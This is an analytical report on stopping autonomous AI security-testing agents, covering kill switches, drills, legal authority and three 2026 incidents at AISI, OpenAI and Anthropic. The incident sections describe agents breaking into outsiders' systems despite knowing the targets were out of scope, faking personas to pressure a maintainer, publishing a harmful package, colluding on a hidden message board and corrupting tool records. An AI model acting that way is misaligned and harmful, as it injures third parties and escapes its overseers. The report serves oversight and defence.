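Long decisions are the worst case when agents keep running in the meantime. Astra Security reports that HO-003 gives operators 15 minutes to decide on exploiting a weakness or moving from one machine to another. That is reasonable while the action waits at a gate. But if an operator took 15 minutes over an alert while twenty agents kept running, the agents would complete 9,650 actions, including those completed while the operator noticed the alert and stopped them.

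The result is a count of actions, which is a poor measure of harm. Most of the 950 may be harmless searches, but a single trial order is enough to cause a false charge. One action may also start a script that sends thousands of requests. A fast stop helps most when damage accumulates, as when a shop becomes overloaded or customer records pile up. It does little against an act completed in one step, so approval gates have to stop those acts beforehand.

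The calculation also assumes that all twenty agents are doing harm. Perhaps only one is, and the operator doesn't know which. Pausing all twenty loses a few minutes of work from the other 19, but looking for the harmful agent first gives it time to do more damage. In an ordinary test, the operator should therefore pause them all before looking for it.

### The harm of stopping midway

A sudden stop can itself cause damage. NHIMG lists partial state, incomplete logs and orphaned tasks, which somebody then has to clear up by hand. It also describes some agents as "load-bearing", meaning a business process depends on them. Stopping an agent halfway through 500 customer refunds could leave some customers paid, some unpaid and one or two whose refund status is unclear.

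This objection is weaker for security tests. Customers can buy socks whether or not the web-shop test is running, so if the test is stopped, the owner loses a few hours of testing and perhaps a fee. The objection is stronger when the test changes something. If the agent has altered a setting on the shop's server to demonstrate a flaw, and the operator ends the test before the agent can restore it, the stop leaves the shop exposed. On industrial equipment the danger can be physical. A simulated water plant like the one in Ho's experiment could stay in an unsafe state after the agent was stopped, because ending the agent doesn't close a valve that it opened.

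A misbehaving agent should still be stopped before it finishes the job. It is often a bad choice to clean up its own mess, particularly if it has misunderstood what it is working on. A better precaution is to keep every risky step short and write down beforehand how someone else can reverse it. The plan for changing a server setting could include the old value and the phone number of the engineer who can restore it. If no one can explain how to stop a step safely halfway through, the owner should keep that step out of an automated test.

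Steering is a reasonable alternative to stopping when the agent is behaving well and only the timing is a problem. Suppose the shop begins an unplanned sale at 02:00 and the owner wants less test traffic. The operator can tell the agent to finish its current check, undo its changes to the shop and work on the report, and can lower the rate limit in the harness to enforce the reduction. If the agent ignores the instruction, the operator has lost a minute or two and can still stop it.

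### Finding and removing what the agent left

A human tester knows what she created during a test. In an article for BCS, the barrister Richard Hanstock observes that after an agent's test, somebody else has to reconstruct the work from the agent's logs. Stopping the agent abruptly makes this harder, because it may have created something in its last seconds without logging it.

The harness can make changes easier to undo after a stop by recording each one before it happens. When the web-shop agent asks to upload a harmless text file as proof of a flaw, the harness can first write the file's name, location and time in a register, together with the action that would remove it, and then run the call. If the test ends a second later, the register may list a file that was never uploaded, but an engineer can check that in a minute. Recording the change afterwards would risk leaving a file on the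 server that nobody knows about.

The engineer then cleans up by working backwards through the register, because later changes may depend on earlier ones. If the agent created a test customer and then placed a file in that customer's folder, deleting the customer first might make the file harder to find. Before deleting anything, the engineer should copy whatever the report needs as evidence.

The register contains only the changes the harness could detect, so the engineer needs to work through it and also compare the shop with the record of its earlier state, including user accounts, files on the server, settings, scheduled tasks, open sessions and recent orders. Real customers will have changed some of these during the night, so a test account and a known source address again make the agent's traces much easier to pick out. The testing firm has to search its own systems too, since customer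 data may remain in the agent's notes or in a saved copy of its environment.

CodeWall's *Safety & Guardrails* claims that the company's tests clean up their artefacts after each engagement and that customers can stop any test immediately from the dashboard. Both are the vendor's claims about its own product. A customer could check the cleanup claim by running a test on an unaltered copy of the shop, stopping it halfway and comparing the copy with the original.

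NHIMG notes that a kill switch typically can't reverse calls to outside systems. The shop can cancel the agent's trial order in its own database, but the payment partner has already handled the charge and has its own records to correct. Someone has to phone the partner, explain what happened and follow its instructions.

Clean-up also needs permission. In the web-shop contract, the testers' authority ends at 04:00, so an employee of the testing firm who logs in at 04:20 to delete a file is no more authorized than the agent would be. The rules of engagement can settle this, for example by allowing a named person to remove listed items until noon, with no further testing, or by leaving all removal to the shop's own engineers.

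### Knowing when to press it

Vendors have begun to sell kill switches as products. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports that CrowdStrike, an American security company, has launched one as part of its monitoring platform. The company says a defender can use it to stop an agent where it runs, keep it from restarting and cut off its access to the organisation's network. These are three parts of a full stop, which would also require revoking passwords and removing files. The article includes no independent test of the product.

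Ariel Parnes of Mitiga told Cybernews that "a brake doesn’t tell you when to press it". He thinks the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, stopping it in time and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga is also a security company, so Parnes is hardly a neutral critic, but the delay calculation supports him, because the switch accounts for five of the 95 seconds in the example.

The objection is strongest for a large company where hundreds of employees have connected agents to its systems. A security test is an easier case because the operator knows that the agent is running, which machine it uses, what it may access and when it should finish. The owner and the testing firm can agree in advance on halting conditions and on stopping when in doubt, and software can apply many of the conditions automatically.

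Parnes's objection still holds for harm that nobody thought to measure. If no one is counting the customer records the agent opens, even a perfect switch will go unused while the agent opens 20,000. The firm can add conditions to its list after each surprise, but it can't be sure the list is complete.

### Stand-down drills

An operator may not need the kill switch for months, and in that time it can stop working without anyone noticing. Other controls run constantly, so their faults are soon noticed. Logan Kelly, writing on the blog of the vendor Waxell, compares the kill switch to a backup that nobody has tried to restore. Kelly gives three plausible examples of how it could fail, but does not present them as measured failures. A change to the login system could make the revocation request return an error that nobody reads. An upgrade could change how the software registers secondary agents,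 so that the kill switch no longer finds them. Or the firm could move its agents to a hosting service that does not always carry out a command to terminate.

A stand-down drill tests for such faults. Homeland Security News Wire describes it as a check that an agent told to stand down has stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. The article recommends that organisations give agents no access until they are sure the agents will obey. Checking that access is cut off is more useful than checking obedience, because an agent that obeys in a drill may not obey in an unfamiliar situation, whereas an agent without a network connection cannot harm the shop whether or not it obeys. A good drill should therefore include a run in which nobody tells the agent to stop and the outside controls must stop it on their own.

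For the web shop, the firm could hold a drill on an isolated copy a week before the test:

1. Start as many agents as the real test will use, and wait until they are busy, with at least one long scan and one scheduled task.
2. Have someone other than the usual operator press the switch, without warning the people who watch the logs.
3. Record the time of the last tool call in the harness, the last connection at the firewall and the last request in the shop copy's own log.
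4. Try the revoked password, an old login session and a restart of the test. All three should fail.
5. Wait until after the scheduled task was due, and confirm that it didn't run.
6. Have an engineer who didn't watch the test find everything that the agents left behind.

Comparing the three times in the third step can reveal a program that kept running after the agent that started it had stopped. This has happened if the harness recorded its last call after four seconds but the shop copy was still receiving requests after 50 seconds. A vendor who measured only the harness would report a four-second stop in good faith.

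Homeland Security News Wire says drills must include agents working as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they can do together. A group also has more parts that a shutdown could miss. With twenty agents, each holding two logins and running three programs, the switch has to disable 100 logins and programs in addition to the agents themselves, and missing even one may keep part of the test going.

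Buyers can ask for the same exercise. Astra Security recommends running the acceptance tests in the standard's appendices before deployment, including one that checks whether the kill switch responds within SC-009's limits. Astra sells such a platform, and its customers should follow this advice when buying it. A successful drill shows only that the switch worked with one version of the software on one day, so the firm should repeat it after any change to the harness, the login system or the hosting.

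### Who may stop a test, and who must

IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should be able to stop AI that is part of a company's software. In a security test, either side should be able to stop it without the other's consent. The shop's engineer may be the first to see that customers can't pay, while the operator may be the first to see a strange command. HO-009 fits this arrangement because its title calls for authority among several operators and a handover between them.

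Stopping should be easier than starting again. In the web-shop test, anyone on duty at either firm might be allowed to pause the test, and either the operator or the engineer on call could end it alone. Resuming could then require both of them. A nervous colleague may cause a few unnecessary pauses, but nobody has to persuade anyone else in the middle of the night before stopping the agent.

Other companies can also interrupt the test, even though no contract gives them a role in it. The payment partner can block traffic to its server, and the company that hosts the model can cut off the firm's account. Either may do so without warning the operator. If the harness suddenly loses access to the model, it should trigger a full stop, because the scans and logins that the agent opened will still be active.

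Under some conditions, the operator must stop the test. APTS has a Tier 1 requirement for "Legal and Compliance Escalation Triggers" (HO-014), and Astra Security reports that the standard calls for an immediate kill-and-preserve response when one occurs. In the web-shop test, discovering another company's customer records would be a sensible trigger. The operator shouldn't spend 15 minutes deciding whether to continue, and shouldn't delete the evidence.

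Most other duties have to come from the contract. Hanstock argues that testing contracts have covered most of the risks for three decades, but that an agent also needs a coded rule to stop once it has verified a weakness, as well as contractual rate limits and automatic stop conditions. The harness settings should match the contract. If the contract forbids more than ten requests a second and the harness is set to 100, the firm will breach the contract even if the agent works correctly.

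It is less certain what the customer's permission covers. Liability under Britain's Computer Misuse Act depends on authority, and Parliament wrote the Act with human decisions in mind. Hanstock considers it unsettled whether a customer's authorisation of a testing firm extends to actions the firm's agent chose itself, and this is more doubtful if the firm can't pass its authority on to the platform it uses. No British court has settled the question in a reported case. Some contracts now include a warranty that authorisation covers autonomous actions, but no court has tested one.

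Such a clause can shift the cost of an accident between the shop and the testers, but it can't bind the payment partner, which never signed it. The operator therefore has a strong reason to stop the test as soon as a mistake comes to light. An agent's unexpected visit to the partner's server may be an accident, but the British offence depends on knowing that access is unauthorised, and an operator who watches the visit continue plainly has that knowledge.

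Hanstock mentions the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a possible model for reform. While a self-driving feature is in use, that law protects the person in the vehicle from prosecution for the manner of driving and places liability on the authorised company behind the system. A similar rule for security testing would give the platform's maker a strong motive to build a good stop switch. It might also weaken the operator's motive to use the switch, so any such law would need to preserve a duty to intervene.

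Hanstock also warns that if the shop identifies the testing agent only by a shared password, an intruder could pose as the agent and attack under cover of the test. Stopping the test completely helps to expose such an intruder. If traffic like the test's continues after the firm has shut everything down, the shop should treat it as a real attack unless the firm can quickly trace it to a forgotten program.

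Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the best-known legal rule on stopping an AI system. Once it takes effect, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to intervene in it or bring it to a halt "in a safe state", with a stop button or something similar. It probably won't apply to most testing tools, because the high-risk category covers only the safety parts of certain regulated products and listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Testing a web shop is not a listed use. Even for critical infrastructure, the Act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity from the safety components that count as high-risk. Testing a high-risk system, such as software that selects job applicants, doesn't by itself make the testing tool high-risk either. A tool with a broader purpose could still fall under the Act, so a vendor whose product also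 controls equipment would need legal advice.

In the United States, the proposed laws are aimed at AI developers. IT Brew reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button" for the same purpose. IT Brew's article, published after 28 September, still describes both as proposals, so neither yet requires anything of testing firms.

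A national switch would halt a model for everyone, which is too broad a response for an operator with one misbehaving agent. IT Brew notes that such a halt could disrupt critical services that depend on the model, and Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security calls a universal switch "near impossible to implement today". Even if the switch worked, it would stop only the model. The port scan on the testing firm's machine would continue, the test account would stay open, and the uploaded file would remain on the shop's server until somebody removed it.

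## Tests that went out of bounds in 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that agents in their security tests had attacked outsiders' systems. All three run such tests to measure how well new models can attack, so none had a customer or a contract like the web shop's. Their staff still had to decide, like any operator, whether to let an agent continue. Their reports give the dates when they saw the activity, when they understood it and when it ended.

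### The three tests

AISI set agents a hacking challenge on two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted it in 122 runs, with internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

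OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator rights and downloaded four private source code repositories. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both nonprofits. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models.

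After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, the earliest in April, an agent broke into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. The agents' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

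| | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it was testing | Seven models on two simulated networks | Models on ExploitGym | Models on challenges with fictional target companies |
| What staff could see at the time | General monitoring of network traffic | Security alerts from its own infrastructure | Very little, as nobody monitored the logs live |
| What revealed the problem | An alert about unusual data transfers on 28 July | An alert about unusual account activity on 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | A review of old records that began on 23 July |
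| Time from the attack's start to its discovery | Up to three days | Nine days | About 12 weeks or more for the earliest case |
| What ended the activity | Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert | Many runs ended on 12 July for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July | No operator intervened; one model stopped by itself |

Agents went out of bounds in 8% of AISI's runs but in about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI's comes from one hard challenge with open internet access and Anthropic's from a large collection of different tests. AISI's runs also influenced one another, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. This makes the figures for individual models hard to interpret. Claude Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in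 1 of 35, but Mythos 5 might have done so fewer than nine times if its 43 runs had been isolated.

### Discovery by indirect signals

None of the three organisations learned of the problem from a monitor built to watch its agents. AISI's security team saw data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which disguises where traffic comes from. The alert did not show what the agent was trying to do, but a machine in that test had no obvious reason to send data that way, so the staff in charge of the test began reading the agent's records within minutes. They found the malicious code it had offered to the open-source project.

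OpenAI's discovery depended more on luck. The alert of 19 July concerned agents interfering with OpenAI's own infrastructure, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files they had preserved and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone after 13 July, the link might have taken much longer to find.

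Hugging Face had noticed the attack much sooner but couldn't tell who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the company announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent, and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but couldn't identify the model from them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. For three days, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

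The web shop's payment partner would have the same difficulty if it spotted the agent at 02:00, because it has no copy of the contract and no number to call. A testing firm could shorten the delay by putting its name and an emergency phone number in every web request its agent sends. An intruder could copy these details, so the partner should still block the traffic before calling.

### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

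Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI itself gives their dates. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool reported port scanning across the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

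That advice is understandable, because agents in security tests routinely scan ports. But tracing an alert to a test shows only who caused it, and the responders also needed to know whether the test allowed the activity. An engineer at the web shop could make the same mistake by recognising the testing firm's address in a burst of odd traffic and going back to sleep while the agent works on the wrong server.

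A week later, on 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again within about a day, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. The staff had repaired the weakness they knew about, but they gave the agents the same kind of task again, and the agents kept looking for other routes. Before an operator resumes a test after an incident like this, somebody should be able to explain both why the agent left its bounds and what let it do so.

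OpenAI also reports that when the service failed, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered, though another team had seen such activity in May. OpenAI now plans to put in writing which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, and to make clearer who may pause a test.

These signals look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The company was running tens of thousands of agents, so a rule to stop at every port scan would have ended many harmless tests. A reasonable compromise would have been to pause on 27 June while someone checked what the agents were permitted to scan.

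Dividing the response time into noticing, deciding and stopping, as earlier, shows where each organization lost time. AISI needed up to 72 hours to notice and less than an hour to stop. Cutting that final hour to a minute would have shortened the episode by less than 2%. OpenAI received the June alert two weeks before the attack and lost the time deciding what it meant. Anthropic lost nearly all of its time before anyone looked, which took at least 12 weeks in the earliest case.

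### Who limited the damage

Much of the protection came from outside the organisations running the tests. The open-source maintainer refused the malicious code in AISI's case. A member of the public who received suspicious code from an agent opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's remaining agents itself. In one of Anthropic's cases, a public software registry automatically removed a harmful package after about an hour.

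Outsiders can't reliably detect when a test has gone out of bounds. The package had already run on 15 real systems, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The organisations also differed in how completely they could stop their tests. AISI ended all the runs, isolated the machines and closed internal access to its most capable models. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious records and before it knew what had happened. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July but did not report until 23 July that all work with the family of models involved had been shut down, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Responders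 also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

A testing firm with one agent has a far easier job than a laboratory with many copies of a model in different departments. But the version found on 29 July shows why a firm needs a complete list of its running agents before it has to stop them. OpenAI is building tools that can halt tests across the company by type of task, agent or workload.

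### Reasoning that nobody read in time

The records of these tests contained much clearer warnings than the alerts did. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw written reasoning. One agent had written, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

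Such passages are almost ideal material for a reasoning monitor because the agent states the limit, and that its action would break it, before going ahead. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for this kind of awareness and found that agents often wrote that their conduct was unintended. They found no agent that had decided the attack was a legitimate part of its task.

Nobody read these passages in time because OpenAI's reasoning monitors had mainly covered its internal coding agents. The investigators first saw the transcripts at the end of July, more than two weeks after the attack, when they could only use the reasoning to explain what had happened. An operator who buys a platform that "records full reasoning" should therefore find out what monitors the record during the test and whether that monitor can pause the agent.

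These passages make OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach more believable. But the transcripts can't show how many false alarms those monitors would raise, because OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for agents connected with the message board or the intrusion. Measuring false alarms would require the reasoning of the many agents that stayed within bounds.

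Anthropic reports that in five of its six runs the model recognised at some point that its target was real, and in the sixth it considered whether it was on the real internet. A monitor that paused a run whenever the model raised this possibility could have caught all six. It would also have interrupted many harmless runs, since models often raise it in simulations too. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the 141,006 runs, it would have produced about 1,410 false alerts alongside six true ones. This might still be worthwhile for a laboratory that can pause one run among thousands with almost no disruption.

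Reading the reasoning afterwards was slow and expensive too. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), and Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They found no sign that it had lied to them but say they might not have noticed if it had. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also made some tool records unreliable, though the cases the investigators found were small and obvious.

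The agents' reasoning in the transcripts suggests that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. This corrects an early report in Fortune (2026), which said in July that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. A model made these classifications, and the investigators didn't have time to check them closely. The difference wouldn't have mattered to an operator deciding whether to halt the test, because neither motive gave the agents permission to enter Hugging Face.

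No agent tried to warn a person, and the investigators found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered it. One agent wrote that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task, and others saw no way to reach anybody. A harness could easily provide a tool call that pauses the test and messages the operator. These agents might have ignored it, since most were willing to take part, but a few showed restraint. One refused to join the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

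### What the models believed about their targets

The agents that attacked Hugging Face generally knew it was out of scope. Anthropic's models began with a false belief from their instructions and responded differently when evidence against it appeared.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real website's address. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and broke in. It extracted passwords and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never made it stop. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

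Claude Mythos 5 published the harmful software package. Early in its run, it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that somebody had staged them. It never reconsidered this, even when real computers began installing the package.

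An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the challenge, inferred that the target was real, and stopped without prompting.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because it had told the models that everything they could reach was simulated. That is a fair description of much of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7 least well. Anthropic says in its summary that the model continued because it assumed the real systems were part of the challenge, but in its detailed account it reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

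Anthropic also sees some evidence that newer models behave better, because only the most recent of the three stopped. However, one run is weak evidence, the scenarios differed, and the model had already broken into a company before it stopped. The company calls for more testing before anyone relies on this pattern.

AISI's analysis so far gives a mixed picture of when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering or limit their internet use, because such instructions had previously seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

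These differences affect which remedy would have worked. Correct information about the targets might have stopped Mythos 5, which had written that the act would be wrong if the systems were real. It would probably have done little to stop the agents that knew Hugging Face was off limits. An enforced list of permitted destinations doesn't depend on what the agent believes. AISI already used such detailed network controls in all its other tests and is now adding them to its simulated networks.

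### Agents with tasks they couldn't complete

In all three cases, agents went out of bounds when they couldn't do the task as its designers intended. At OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

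Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions that made it seem, wrongly, that they could succeed only by leaving the intended scope. Two of Anthropic's three incidents began when the model couldn't reach its simulated target. But AISI also saw agents leave the scope in some runs where they had everything they needed, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the conduct.

A long period without progress is thus a reason for the operator to look more closely, even if every call so far has been permitted. In the web-shop test, the agent might spend an hour on a login page that has no flaw. The operator could end that step and let the agent record that it found nothing. It helps if the instructions state that "no weakness found" is an acceptable result, since this should be good news for the owner paying for the test. In a laboratory test that awards points only for a successful attack, the agent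 has no such way to finish.

AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. A commercial tester can't do the same, because nobody knows before the test whether the shop has a flaw.

### Why commercial tests may differ

Laboratories run these tests to find the limits of what a model can do, so they remove safeguards that normally apply to customers' use. AISI and OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and Anthropic ran its models without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its public releases. A research prototype carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents involved to this prototype and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

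In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside an ExploitGym task could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the agents used the company's production harness and instructions. OpenAI also tested its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky tool calls before they run, on some of the transcripts from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found.

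These are the companies' assessments of their own products, and "can fall" describes a favourable result rather than an average. A decrease is still plausible, because it should help to have a harness that checks calls and to mention limits in the instructions, and the laboratories had done little of either.

A testing firm may not get the full benefit, because it needs a model that will carry out attacks, and standard safeguards can prevent that. In the university experiment described earlier, two of the existing agents refused the task. A firm that gets access with weaker filters moves closer to the laboratories' conditions. It would still have production instructions and its own scope checks, so it should find out exactly which safeguards its provider has removed.

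Commercial tests also carry risks that the laboratories tried to avoid by design. The web-shop agent works on a live system from the start and needs a network connection, through which it could reach the payment partner with a single request. A simulated company has no connected third parties unless somebody builds them. But the shop's test uses a few agents for six hours, whereas OpenAI launched tens of thousands, some of which ran for days. Large groups found and shared methods that a single agent would probably have missed.

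In the university experiment, no agent left its scope, but those agents used models from 2025 and worked under constant supervision. A firm that rehearses with its current agent should use the same filters as on the night of the real test. At least one rehearsal should use a copy of the shop with no known flaws, to see what the agent does when there is nothing to find.
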